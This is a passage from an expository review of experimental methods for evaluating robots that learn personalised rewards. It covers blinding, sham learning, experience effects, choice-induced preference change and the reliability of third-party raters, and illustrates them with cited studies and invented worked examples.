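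Real adaptation can also go unnoticed. In *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026), a program tailored its exercises to what users told it. Its users rated its personalisation 3.39, while users of the control program rated theirs 3.40. Experimenters can vary whether a system adapts separately from whether users believe it has adapted.

### Two rewards and two stories

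Combining the swap with the sham gives four groups. Everyone teaches a robot. Half of them then rate behaviour based on the reward inferred from their own teaching, and half rate behaviour based on the reward inferred from a partner's. Within each half, the experimenters tell some people that the robot learned from them and others that it did not. The ratings are invented.

| Reward behind the behaviour | Told "it learned from you" | Told "it did not" |
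|---|---|---|
| Own (real learning) | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Partner's (sham learning) | 4.6 | 4.2 |

With the story held constant, the match effect (the difference between rows within a column) is 1.0 points among people who hear that the robot learned from them and 0.6 points among the others. The story effect (the difference between columns within a row) is 0.8 points when the robot did learn from the person and 0.4 points when it did not.

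The difference between the two match effects, 0.4, is the interaction. It might mean people who think a robot has studied them look for signs of their own habits and enjoy finding them. An interaction in the other direction could mean people are more forgiving of a robot that doesn't suit them when they are told it learned from them, or that good robots were already rated near the top of the scale. The match effect among people told "it did not" is the more cautious estimate here. The effect among those told "it learned from you" is closer to real life, where owners know they trained their robot.

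A study that tells participants the truth and uses neither a swap nor a sham fills only two of the four cells. People with a learning robot hear that it learned, people with another robot hear that it did not, and the difference is 5.6 − 4.2 = 1.4. That difference combines the cautious match effect of 0.6 with 0.8 from the story, and the study can't separate the two. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) has this structure. It compared writing suggestions based on the passages each participant had highlighted with suggestions based on the full texts, and truthfully told each group which kind they were getting. This was fair to the participants, but it means the effect of the suggestion type can't be separated from the effect of believing in it.

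The difference between rows measures personal fit only if the sham row uses a partner's reward. If the sham row used the robot's starting reward, the difference would also include everything the robot learned that would please anyone. Even with a partner's reward, everyone in the first row may have watched their own robot improve during teaching, so familiarity with it can still add to their ratings.

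### Checking the blinding

In a blinded swap, people aren't told whose reward the robot is using, but they can still guess. The swap is working if Ana rates a robot highly because she likes how it loads, but the blinding has failed if she does so out of loyalty after recognising a jerk of the arm from her own demonstration.

Experimenters often check by asking people to guess which behaviour is theirs. A high rate of correct guesses isn't conclusive, because people may be choosing the behaviour they like. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found that people considered an AI's predictions about them more personalised when the predictions were favourable. Basu's passengers mostly preferred the driving they thought was their own.

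Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer the behaviour produced by their own reward, and everyone guesses that the behaviour they prefer is theirs. Then 70% of the guesses will be correct even though nobody has recognised anything. The 30 people who preferred the other behaviour are more informative, because they will all be wrong if guesses only follow preference. If many of them still identify their own, they must have had some other clue.

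Experimenters can also include pairs in which neither behaviour comes from the participant's reward. People who confidently claim one of these behaviours as their own are going by taste or chance. It also helps to ask participants for their reasons. An answer like "It felt right" is harmless, but Basu and colleagues learned what to disguise from the pilot driver's remark about the tight brake. Their final disguise may still have been imperfect, since participants picked out their own style in 33% to 54% of cases per task, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four styles. However, someone who knows roughly how they drive could score that well without recognising a recording.

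In sham-learning studies, experimenters check whether participants believed the cover story, and the answer depends on how and when they ask. None of von Felten's participants suspected deception, even when the interviewer raised it. When Kloft and colleagues asked after revealing the truth, 27 of 64 people said they had fully believed in the AI, 27 had partly believed and 10 had not. Some of the doubters may have started doubting only after they learned the truth.

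Sandra and colleagues excluded 12 people from the analysis, six from each group, because they had brought up the placebo effect. A reviewer worried that this could bias the result and asked for an analysis of everyone. Sandra and colleagues replied that they were interested only in people who believed the treatment was personalised to them.

Excluding participants who doubt the story is defensible when the aim is to measure the effect of belief. It is riskier in a study of inferred rewards, because a bad reward can itself cause doubt. Suppose 40 people are told that a robot learned from them, when it actually learned from a partner. Thirty notice nothing odd and rate it 5. Ten notice that it does nothing they taught it, stop believing the story and rate it 2. The average is 4.25. If people whose robots really learned from them give an average of 5.0, the match effect is 0.75. Excluding the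 ten doubters raises the sham average to 5.0 and reduces the match effect to zero, because it removes the people who noticed that the reward was wrong. Experimenters should therefore analyse everyone in the group to which they were assigned, and report the results for believers separately.

### Deception and ways around it

The experimenter can run a blinded swap without lying, by telling participants that some of the behaviour may come from a robot they trained. Sham learning requires lying to participants, as does any design that tells them a robot did not learn from them when it did.

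Researchers usually explain the deception afterwards and let people withdraw their data, as Kosch and colleagues did. Sandra and colleagues tested healthy adults partly to avoid deceiving people who were seriously ill. They gave participants only a partial explanation on the day and the full one after data collection ended, presumably to keep word from spreading among students at the same university.

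Withholding information can be enough when the question doesn't depend on participants believing a particular story. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The chatbot either used earlier conversations, used a survey the person had filled in, or had no personal information. Participants learned which version they had used only at the end, when they could also ask for their data to be deleted. How competent and useful they found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation.

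Unlike deceiving people about word puzzles, deceiving them about robots can put them at physical risk. Someone who thinks a feeding robot has learned how she moves her head may relax when she ought to be careful. Showing people recordings, or robots behind a barrier, would avoid this risk. Medical researchers have also looked for alternatives to lying. *What techniques might be used to harness placebo effects in non-malignant pain?* suggests that researchers continue to focus on giving placebos openly, and notes that some patients accept consenting to deception in advance. Before a robot study, researchers could warn participants that some of what they hear about the robots may be untrue, and ask for their consent.

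Experimenters could also vary belief without deceiving anyone, by telling people the true odds that the robot learned from them. In one group of 40, 30 people would rate behaviour learned from their own reward and 10 would rate behaviour learned from a partner's, and everyone would hear that three in four robots had learned from the person rating them. In another group, the numbers would be reversed and everyone would hear that the odds were one in four. Each group would contain both kinds of reward, so the experimenters could still estimate all four cells of the table. The contrast in belief would be weaker, so the study would need more participants to detect it, and some of them will ignore the odds.

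## Naive and experienced raters

Blinding can hide whose reward a robot is running, but a rater's hours of practice can still affect her comparison. Experimenters can study this effect by comparing people who have used a robot with people who have not, or by following the same people from their first contact. Experimenters who compare different people may mistake existing differences between them for effects of experience. Following the same people avoids this error but has its own statistical problem, which psychologists who studied choice overlooked for half a century.

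### Newcomers and knowledgeable users tune an exoskeleton

Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) asked 24 people to find the settings they liked best on a motorised ankle exoskeleton. Twelve had never used an exoskeleton and twelve were knowledgeable users. While walking on a treadmill, the participants touched points on a blank grid on a screen. One direction on the grid changed how strongly the device pushed and the other changed when in the stride it pushed, but nobody told them this. In the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings*, Ingraham called them "totally blinded" and was surprised at how precisely they could identify their preferences. Newcomers took an average of one minute and 45 seconds to find their preferred settings.

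As the newcomers gained experience, they came to prefer stronger assistance. The knowledgeable users preferred much stronger assistance than the newcomers did.

Belief is an unlikely explanation because the grid was blank, so nobody could have picked a high setting on the grounds that experts use one. The device also learned nothing, so the experiment measures how a person's highest-rated setting changes with exposure. Because of such changes, a later rating is a poor test of whether a robot inferred the right reward in a first session. Suppose a newcomer wants 10 units of torque, and a month later she wants 15. A robot that correctly inferred 10 in the first session would now get a poor rating from her, while one that wrongly inferred 15, which she would have disliked on the first day, would get a good one.

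People do not necessarily prefer the setting they tried first. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025), participants got used to a predefined pattern of assistance before an algorithm inferred a reward from their choices between alternatives. Their final settings varied from person to person instead of staying at the default. Most participants then consistently chose their final setting over an altered version of it, though by then they may also have been more used to the final setting.

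Measuring energy use does not show which preference is right. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 11 people who were new to exoskeletons adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton with a thumbstick. They took 10.9 minutes on average and arrived at very different settings. Moving any one of the timings by up to 8% of a stride made no significant difference to how much energy the device saved, so choices within that range were a matter of what people liked.

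### Who becomes experienced

The gap between the two groups of ankle exoskeleton users could be due to self-selection, because someone who hates having a motor push her foot is unlikely to become a knowledgeable user. But self-selection cannot explain why the newcomers' own preferences rose, and both results link experience with a preference for more assistance. Tiredness could also explain the newcomers' change, since a tired walker may want more help regardless of what she has learned.

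Self-selection alone could produce a large difference between new and experienced owners' ratings of household robots. Suppose half the buyers of a dishwasher robot rate it 6 from the first day and the other half rate it 3, for an average of 4.5. Within a month, the second group returns its robots. The average among experienced owners is now 6, although nobody's opinion has changed.

Studies outside the laboratory are especially prone to this mistake. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that most of them study isolated encounters or pool interactions from different users, and few follow the same people through repeated encounters. Pooled ratings of a café robot could rise just because customers who dislike it stop coming.

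Skill is harder to rule out because it is a large part of experience. According to *Optimized hip-knee-ankle exoskeleton assistance reduces the metabolic cost of walking*, experienced participants can walk comfortably with larger torques than newcomers can. The knowledgeable users may therefore have wanted more torque because they could use it, not because their tastes had changed. In the dishwasher example, an owner who has learned to stack plates well may prefer a faster robot that would have broken her plates a month earlier.

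How much practice makes someone experienced depends on the measure. In *An outdoor dual-task study on cognitive-motor interference during exoskeleton-assisted walking*, people did three short walks with the device within about 20 minutes. They reported that the later walks were less physically and mentally demanding, and the improvement levelled off after the second. But they did worse on a mental task than when they walked without the device, so a researcher who relied on reported effort might have called them fully adapted too early. Poggensee and Collins found that energy use could take hours of walking to settle.

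### A robot that fails until people understand it

Experience also gives people better information about what a robot can do. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 60 people clear a table with a robot arm three times in a row. The person could put cups in a bin, move the bins or empty a bottle of water, and the robot could move two bottles from the table to another bin. The bottle farthest from the robot was full, and the robot could not lift it unless the person emptied it first. The robot could also knock a bin off the table while reaching for the nearer bottle. Participants did not know either of these things at the start.

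The score was the number of objects in the bins at the end of a round. If the robot went for both bottles and the person only cleared the cups, the robot failed and they scored 0. If the person had also moved the bin and emptied the bottle, they scored 4 with the same robot action.

In one condition, with 11 people, the robot went for both bottles every time. In the second round, 73% of them gave the best response, which was to empty the far bottle, and by the third round everyone did. Because the robot's plan never changed, any improvement in the score came from the people.

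Nikolaidis and colleagues model the person as starting with wrong expectations about the robot's actions. Each time the robot takes an action, she learns its true payoffs with probability α. If an action scores 0 with someone who does not understand it and 4 with someone who does, the expected score in round t is

4[1 − (1 − α)^(t−1)].

With α = 0.9, the value the researchers assumed, the expected scores are 0, 3.6 and 3.96. A robot with a fixed plan would seem to improve quickly, and its ratings would probably rise too.

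What people learned was specific to what they had seen. In another condition, the robot took only the near bottle in the first round and went for both in the second. Six of the ten participants did not realise that it would be unable to lift the far bottle, and left the water in. They had as much experience of the robot as anyone else, but they had not seen it try to lift that bottle. Similarly, an owner who compares her dishwasher robot with her neighbour's after a month has experience of only her own robot's reward.

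### Getting used to how a robot moves

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, studied how people's expectations change while a robot's reward stays fixed. They showed 25 people 13 videos of a two-armed robot reaching for a bottle at different places on a table. Before and after the videos, participants saw three possible reaches for each of six situations and picked the one they had expected. They picked the robot's actual reach 62% of the time before the videos and 77% afterwards.

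For another group, the researchers changed the robot's cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) so that the robot moved its shoulder more and its wrist less than a person would. Participants adapted only partly to this unusual reward. Their accuracy rose from 34% to 48%, but in tests that included the more natural reach as an option, they still chose it 48% of the time and chose the kind of reach they had just been watching 43% of the time. Showing 21 or 29 videos instead of 13 did not raise the final accuracy.

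Dragan and Srinivasa then asked 16 people to stand as close to the robot as they could while feeling confident that its arm would not hit them. After watching the robot move, people stood an average of 7.35 inches closer than before, and eight of the 16 stood too close to be safe. Participants' ratings of how comfortable they would be working beside the robot barely changed, from 6.52 to 6.56 out of 7. The ratings were already near the top of the scale, so a study that used only the questionnaire would have missed the change. However, no group stood beside the robot twice without watching it move, and some people might have stepped closer the second time anyway.

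### Novelty wears off, and updates may renew it

People can rate a robot highly because it is new to them. Hata and colleagues cite research on other interactive technologies in which engagement surged and then settled, with the novelty effect strongest just after people received a system or someone modified it.

When a study compares a learning robot with a fixed one, each update can make the learning robot seem new again. Some of its lead may therefore come from novelty, even if the updates don't improve it. Experimenters could check by changing the fixed robot at the same times in ways that don't improve it, such as moving its arm along a different but equally good path.

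There is little evidence on how long novelty lasts with robots. In *Will People Enjoy a Robot Trainer?* (2026), one runner trained with a pacing robot over several sessions. He found it slightly less fun after the first session, while his ratings of its helpfulness, ease of use and trustworthiness stayed roughly level. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which people repeatedly played a game with a robot. At least some of their impressions formed within two minutes and then remained stable. Neither result suggests that novelty dominates every rating, but they cover only one runner and one game.

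The effects of novelty and skill on ratings can also cancel out. Eggers and colleagues found higher ratings for the first robot people met, whereas Luciani and colleagues found higher ratings for later trials in an exoskeleton. If the two effects are equally large, ratings stay flat, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the person had not changed.

### Whose verdict counts?

If newcomers prefer robot B and experienced users prefer robot A, a researcher who wants to know which robot learned the right reward has to decide which group's preference to trust.

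A naive rater is useful because she has not had time to adapt to either robot. If she prefers robot A at first sight, the reason cannot be that she has learned to stack plates to suit it. Her opinion also matters in practice, because a patient who dislikes a device on the first day may refuse to wear it again.

A naive rater may not understand what she is judging. In the table-clearing experiment, the robot's best plan over three rounds was to go for both bottles, because people learned from an early failure to empty the bottle. Someone who rated the robot after the first round would have seen only the failure. Newcomers to the ankle exoskeleton likewise chose less assistance than they later wanted.

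Experience with a robot does not always make a user's judgment a better guide. People tend to trust someone who has tried both options, but most experienced robot users have tried only one. Half of the people in Dragan and Srinivasa's last experiment knew more about how the robot moved but still stood where it could hit them.

A fairer rater would understand both robots without having practised more with either. Experimenters could tell newcomers what each robot can and cannot do, which would give them some of the information that experienced raters have without the habits that come from practice. They could also assign the practice at random and have everyone rate both robots, as in this invented example.

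| Practised for a month with | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Robot B | 4.9 | 5.1 |

The group that practiced with A rates A 5.5 and B 4.5, while the group that practiced with B rates A 4.9 and B 5.1, so each group prefers the robot it knows. Familiarity raises a robot's rating by an average of ½[(5.5 − 4.9) + (5.1 − 4.5)] = 0.6. Averaged across both groups, A still leads B by ½[(5.5 − 4.5) + (4.9 − 5.1)] = 0.4. Random assignment also deals with self-selection, as long as the researchers collect ratings from people who give up halfway through the month.

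This works best for raters who taught neither robot, because teaching is itself practice.

### Does choosing change a preference or reveal it?

Experimenters can instead compare the same teacher's ratings before and after she teaches a robot. Suppose an owner rates ten recordings of a robot loading a dishwasher, teaches her own robot by choosing between pairs of movements, and then rates the same recordings again. She now rates the style her robot learned higher and the styles she rejected lower. This suggests that teaching the robot changed her preferences, but she may have liked that style all along and her first ratings may have measured her preferences badly.

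Psychologists have argued over the same ambiguity in the free-choice paradigm, an experimental method that Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate a set of objects, choose between two that they rated similarly, and rate everything again. Typically the chosen object goes up and the rejected one goes down, which psychologists call spreading:

spread = (chosen − rejected, second rating) − (chosen − rejected, first rating).

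After people choose between two options, they often rate the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower than before, an effect called spreading. The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance: giving up something attractive is uncomfortable, so people talk themselves into liking what they chose. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argue that spreading can appear even if nobody's preferences change.

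For example, suppose a person's true liking for any movement is either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and each of her ratings is randomly one point too high or one point too low. She rates both movement A and movement B 6. Each could be a 5 that she overrated or a 7 that she underrated, so there are four equally likely cases. She then chooses the movement she truly prefers, or tosses a coin if she likes them equally.

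| True liking of A and B | Choice | Average second rating of chosen and rejected | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | Either | 5 and 5 | 0 |
| 5 and 7 | B | 7 and 5 | 2 |
| 7 and 5 | A | 7 and 5 | 2 |
| 7 and 7 | Either | 7 and 7 | 0 |

On average, the chosen movement's rating rises from 6 to 6.5 and the rejected one's falls from 6 to 5.5. This produces a spread of 1.0 even though her true liking never changed, because the movement she chose was more likely to be the underrated one.

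Choices without ratings can mislead in the same way. Chen and Risen discuss an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom in which four-year-olds chose between two stickers they seemed to like equally, then between the rejected sticker and a third one. The children picked the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, which the experimenters took as a sign that rejecting it had made it less attractive. But if a child already preferred the chosen sticker (A) to the rejected one (B), only three preference orders are possible once the third sticker (C) is included: ABC, ACB and CAB. C ranks above B in two of them, so a child whose preferences never changed would pick B about a third of the time, not half.

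### Choosing after the second rating

Chen and Risen tested their argument by varying when people made a choice. Eighty people ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before ranking the prints a second time (rate-choose-rate). The other half chose afterward (rate-rate-choose), so their choice could not have affected the second ranking.

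The spread was 2.20 places in the rate-choose-rate group and 1.75 in the rate-rate-choose group, and the difference was not significant. Most of what earlier researchers would have called a change of preference therefore appeared even when both ratings came before the choice.

In that experiment, people made many choices and knew they would receive only one of the prints they picked. Chen and Risen therefore ran another experiment with 100 people who expected to receive the print they chose. The spreads were 1.94 and 0.94 (p = .06). The difference of 1.00, about 0.38 standard deviations, is not negligible, and the experiment may have been too small to establish it.

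Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that stable preferences always produce positive spreading under three mild assumptions: ratings are right on average, choices partly follow preferences, and ratings contain some noise. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found a mistake in the proof. It assumes that if a person's first ratings of two objects differ by some amount, her second ratings will differ by the same amount on average, even though noise may have exaggerated the first difference.

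On the scale from the example above, suppose the person first rates A at 8 and B at 4. These ratings are possible only if her true liking is 7 for A and 5 for B, and she rated A one point too high and B one point too low. She chooses A. Her second ratings average 7 and 5, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 2 and the spread is −2, again without any change in preference.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove, under slightly different assumptions, that the spread must be positive when the first ratings are equal. They also show that it can be positive or negative when the ratings differ. They agree that the paradigm is flawed, but argue that if the bias can be negative, decades of consistently positive results probably reflect some real change. That argument is weaker for the many experiments that used closely rated objects, where the bias is more likely to be positive.

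Experiments that remove the bias are better evidence. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) combined four of them and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of uncorrected studies. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 corrected studies of 2,191 people and found an effect of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no evidence that publication bias explained it. Choosing does change preferences, but by less than the original method suggested.

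### Rating twice before teaching

The same control would work for robots. Everyone first rates a fixed set of recorded behaviours. One group then teaches a robot and rates the recordings again (rate-teach-rate). The other group spends the same time on an unrelated task, rates the recordings again, and then teaches a robot (rate-rate-teach). The recordings stay the same so that the robot's improvement doesn't affect the second ratings.

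At the end, the software has inferred a reward for every person in both groups. For each person, the researchers take two recordings that she first rated equally and check which one scores higher under her inferred reward. They then subtract her second rating of the lower-scoring recording from her second rating of the higher-scoring one.

Suppose this spread is 1.4 points in the rate-teach-rate group and 0.9 in the rate-rate-teach group. The second group had not taught anything yet, so teaching cannot explain its 0.9. Teaching accounts for the other 0.5 points in the first group. A researcher with only the first group might conclude that teaching had moved people's preferences the full 1.4 points towards the robot's reward.

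The 0.9 is also evidence that the robot learned something correct. The inferred reward predicts ratings that people gave before they had any contact with the learning robot, even among recordings that their first ratings did not distinguish. A random reward would give a spread of about zero. Some of the 0.9 may reflect tastes that everyone shares, such as a dislike of broken plates. The researchers could measure how much by repeating the calculation with a reward inferred for someone else. If that gives 0.6, the other 0.3 is specific to the person.

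Differences in timing can distort the comparison. Izuma and Murayama criticise a study in which the control group made its choices three years after the main group, because the choices may have been more or less noisy by then. Even when the timing matches, people who have rated the recordings twice may be clearer about their preferences and teach more consistently. That would raise the 0.9 and make the effect of teaching look too small. Chen and Risen checked for a similar problem by counting how many people chose the print they had first ranked lower, and found 30% in one group and 28% in the other. Robot researchers could check how often the inferred reward contradicts the first ratings in each group.

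Robot studies should not exclude people whose robots seem to have learned the wrong thing. Many free-choice experiments made a similar exclusion. They dropped participants who chose the object they had rated lower, about a quarter of the total, but kept everyone in a control group that made no choice. This alone could create a difference between the groups.

The spread also doesn't capture any change that affects all the ratings equally. If teaching a robot makes people rate every recording half a point higher, out of politeness or general enthusiasm, the difference between two recordings stays the same, but the average rating of the whole set rises by half a point.

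The 0.5 change in spread combines the effect of correcting a robot with the effect of using one that learns from the corrections. To separate them, a third group could correct a robot whose behaviour never changes, with software that infers a reward from their corrections but doesn't run it. If the spread in that group were 1.2, correcting a robot would account for 0.3 of the change, and using one that learns would account for the other 0.2.

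## Third-party raters and stated goals

Teaching a robot can change what the teacher wants, so researchers sometimes ask someone else to judge the result. A third-party rater watches the robot, usually on video, but has never taught it and will never use it.

A stranger who watches a recording of Ana's dishwasher robot has no practice with it, no pride in what it learned, and no reason to be polite to the engineer who installed it. If nobody tells her whether the robot learned from its owner, her belief about that also stays the same for every recording she rates. Exposure h and belief b therefore stay roughly constant while the reward r changes.

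The stranger doesn't know where Ana wants the glasses, though, so she can only judge whether the loading looks good in general or guess what Ana would think of it. She also misses anything a recording doesn't capture, such as how hard the arm pushes when it brushes against someone.

### Accommodation that stays in the recording

An outside rater hasn't adapted to the robot, but the behaviour they watch on screen still includes any accommodation by the user. If Ana has learned to stack plates to suit her robot, the rater sees smooth loading and credits the robot.

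In a similar case, outside raters may have credited a chatbot with the user's accommodation. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, asked users how closely a chatbot's style resembled their own, and asked outsiders to judge the same thing from the transcripts. In one conversation, the user rated the similarity 2 out of 5, while three outsiders rated it 4, 4 and 5. The user had started out formal and the chatbot casual, and the user then became more casual. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user noticed having to adjust, whereas the outsiders may have paid more attention to the later part, where the two styles were alike.

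As with fixed-reward controls, having every robot load the same unsorted heap of plates prevents this.

### Safety and taste

Third-party raters are most useful when everyone applies the same standard. Tsoi, Romero and Vázquez (2024), in *How Do Robot Experts Measure the Success of Social Robot Navigation?*, interviewed specialists from industry and universities about robots that move among people. Avoiding collisions was the only measure that all the specialists considered important. A rater can see from a recording whether a robot hit somebody, regardless of the owner's preferences. A rater can also see whether Korkmaz and Bıyık's robot arm got its block through the hole.

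Annotators in *MEDAL* (2025) checked chatbots' replies for problems. They agreed more than 95% of the time on whether a reply was unsafe or factually wrong, and just over 74% of the time on whether it was repetitive. However, high agreement is easier to reach when a problem is rare. If two annotators each flagged 2% of replies at random, they would still agree 96% of the time.

Personal taste is much harder to judge from outside. For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators read 175 pairs of conversations and guessed which system the user would find more satisfying, or answered "about the same". The two annotators gave the same answer only 47.4% of the time, so at least one of them was wrong about the user in more than half of the comparisons. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.189.

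Agreement can also vary with the quality being judged, even within a single set of conversations. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), outside raters agreed fairly well on whether a reply was relevant (0.612 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar scale) but less on whether it was interesting (0.375).

Adding raters helps with some of this. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, recruited 124 people to rate 200 conversations about films on 18 qualities, with about five raters for each conversation. If V is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between conversations, the reliability of an average over k raters is

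V / [V + (1 − V)/k].

A single rating of satisfaction had a reliability (V) of 0.30, so it was mostly noise, but the average over five raters had a reliability of 0.69. For ratings of how human the speaker seemed, reliability was 0.12 for one rater and only 0.41 for five. Ratings of satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system were also correlated, which Müller and colleagues call a halo effect. Outsiders who answer separate questions about a robot's efficiency and its fit with its owner may also be reporting one overall impression twice.

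These figures measure how well outside raters agree with each other, not with the user. The conversations were also between two people, one of whom played the recommender system. If a thousand strangers rated where Ana's robot puts the glasses, their average would be very reliable, but it would reflect where most people want glasses, which may not be where Ana wants them.

### Users and outsiders judging the same conversation

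HALIE, a 2022 framework for evaluating how people interact with language models, measured first-person and third-party judgments separately. Later studies collected both kinds of judgment for the same conversations.

Numaya and colleagues recruited 39 people, who had 314 conversations with two chatbots about either an emotional experience or a factual topic. Three outsiders then rated each of 96 conversations as if they had been the user. In the emotional conversations, users' and outsiders' ratings of how much they liked the conversation correlated at only 0.14, which was not significantly different from zero. In the factual conversations, the correlation was 0.35. The average ratings for the emotional conversations were almost identical, at 3.47 from users and 3.50 from outsiders, so a researcher who compared only the averages would have concluded that outsiders could substitute for users.

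Noise accounts for some of the disagreement. The outsiders' agreement with each other was below 0.25 on every question. If 0.25 is the reliability of one outsider, the average of three has a reliability of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75/3) = 0.5. The correlation between that average and even a perfectly measured user preference could not exceed √0.5, or about 0.71. Lower agreement would reduce that maximum.

Users liked a chatbot more when they thought it talked like them (correlations of 0.75 and 0.67 in the two kinds of conversation). Third-party ratings of similarity were not significantly related to the users' own. Basu and colleagues found a similar effect in drivers, who liked the car they believed drove like them. Third-party raters would miss this effect, which is an advantage if the user is mistaken about the similarity but a drawback if the user has noticed a real one.

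A user may rate a system higher than an outsider does because she has got used to it or because she knows what she wanted, so the gap between their ratings is a poor measure of accommodation. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared user and outsider ratings, with language models playing the users. The simulated users rated the practical usefulness of their conversations at 1.997 out of 2 on average, and outside annotators rated it at 1.820. Since the simulated users gave full marks 99.68% of the time, their ratings could hardly distinguish one conversation from another.

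A rater who knows the user's goal can judge results better than a third party who doesn't. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), AI agents operated computers on behalf of simulated users, and two people rated 990 of the results without seeing the users' full needs. They agreed more closely with an automated third-party judge (kappas of 0.52 and 0.60) than with the simulated users. But the simulated users knew their full needs, and their ratings better separated successful results from failures.

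### Walking beside the robot

Watching a robot also differs from being near it, even when the robot behaves the same way. *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot* (Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings from 160 people in four groups of 40. One group walked with a real wheeled robot in a laboratory, and another steered a character beside a simulated copy. Each person in the other two groups watched a recording of one of these sessions, filmed from the participant's point of view, and so saw the same robot behaviour as that participant.

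Whether people rated the robot higher after watching it or interacting with it depended on the task. When the task was to follow the robot along a path, people who watched the real robot on video rated its competence at 5.05 out of 7, compared with 4.65 from people who had walked behind it. In a more interactive task, the robot led people to pictures, moved away while they counted objects in them, and came back. People who took part in this task, in the laboratory or the simulation, gave higher ratings than those who watched (5.56 against 5.20). Simulation and laboratory ratings also differed in the path-following task, where people in the simulation rated the robot's ability to understand social situations at 2.60 out of 5, compared with 2.11 in the laboratory.

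The differences in competence were small, about 0.2 standard deviations. Tsoi and colleagues also recruited the laboratory group through flyers and word of mouth but everyone else online, so some of the gap between live and video ratings may come from who took part. Still, researchers can't correct video ratings by adding a fixed amount if video raises ratings in one task and lowers them in another.

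In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) avoided the recruitment problem by showing all 24 participants every viewpoint. In virtual reality, participants watched a robot take the same paths through a group of pedestrians from three positions: overhead, where the pedestrian nearest the robot stood (0.95 metres away at the closest point), and where the farthest pedestrian stood (2.53 metres). Participants rated the robot as significantly more disturbing from the nearest position than from overhead, but their ratings of its sociability did not differ significantly between those two views.

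For one path, the researchers also tested a version in which the robot slowed down and nodded. This table gives the average sociability ratings out of 7.

| Viewpoint | Without the nod | With the nod |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead | 3.99 | 3.99 |
| Nearest pedestrian | 3.50 | 4.48 |

The nod raised the robot's rating by almost a full point when seen from close up but made no difference when seen from overhead, perhaps because it was hard to see from there. The close-up result was one of several comparisons that Agrawal and colleagues did not correct for multiple testing. If a video lowered every rating equally, the loss would cancel when researchers compared two rewards. But a viewpoint that hides the difference between the two robots can make the better one look no better than the other.

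The view also matters during teaching. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) had 31 people judge the same 25 pairs of robot paths once each in virtual reality, first-person video and overhead video. Participants felt more confident of their judgments in virtual reality than with either video. The consistency of their preferences and the behaviour that robots learned from them also differed between the three views. Someone who teaches a robot from overhead recordings may dislike its behaviour when she stands beside it, even if the robot learned exactly what she preferred on the screen.

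### When the experimenter supplies the goal

The stranger's ignorance of the goal matters less if the goal is written down. To know the true reward, experimenters can even choose the goal themselves, much as Cuellar and colleagues assigned people's painting habits.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a method in which a language model revises the features in a robot's reward when a person corrects the robot in words. Twelve people corrected a simulated arm that was carrying a cup of coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. The researchers set the preference in advance, such as keeping the arm away from electronics when it carried the coffee. In each of five stages, participants watched the arm's current movement alongside the ideal one, then typed a correction to bring the arm closer to the ideal.

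The researchers scored the reward that the robot learned by

(R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst),

where R is the true reward of the movement the robot chooses, and R_best and R_worst are those of the best and worst possible movements. If these are 8, 10 and −10, the score is 18/20, or 0.9. For this test, the researchers combined the participants' corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a real arm. FLEX had learned the preset reward by the end of the sequence and kept its high score, while two methods that could only add or only remove features got worse as corrections accumulated. Participants also rated FLEX significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding their intentions.

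This score measures how much of a preset goal reaches the robot's reward through the participant's corrections. Participants can't raise it out of fondness for the robot or politeness, because their opinion is not part of the calculation.

Recovering an assigned goal doesn't show that people endorse the result. A participant who would risk her laptop to get her coffee faster could help the robot reach a perfect score on the assigned goal and still dislike the way it moves. She also has an easier task than an owner at home, because she can see the ideal movement on a screen, while the owner has no video of the behavior she wants.

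The preset goals were also widely shared. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing* acknowledges that its language model handles common preferences easily but fails on personal or counterintuitive ones. A robot could therefore guess that coffee should be kept away from electronics without learning much from the participant. A harder test would be to have half the participants teach the robot to put glasses at the front and the other half teach it to put them at the back, so that no default could suit everyone.

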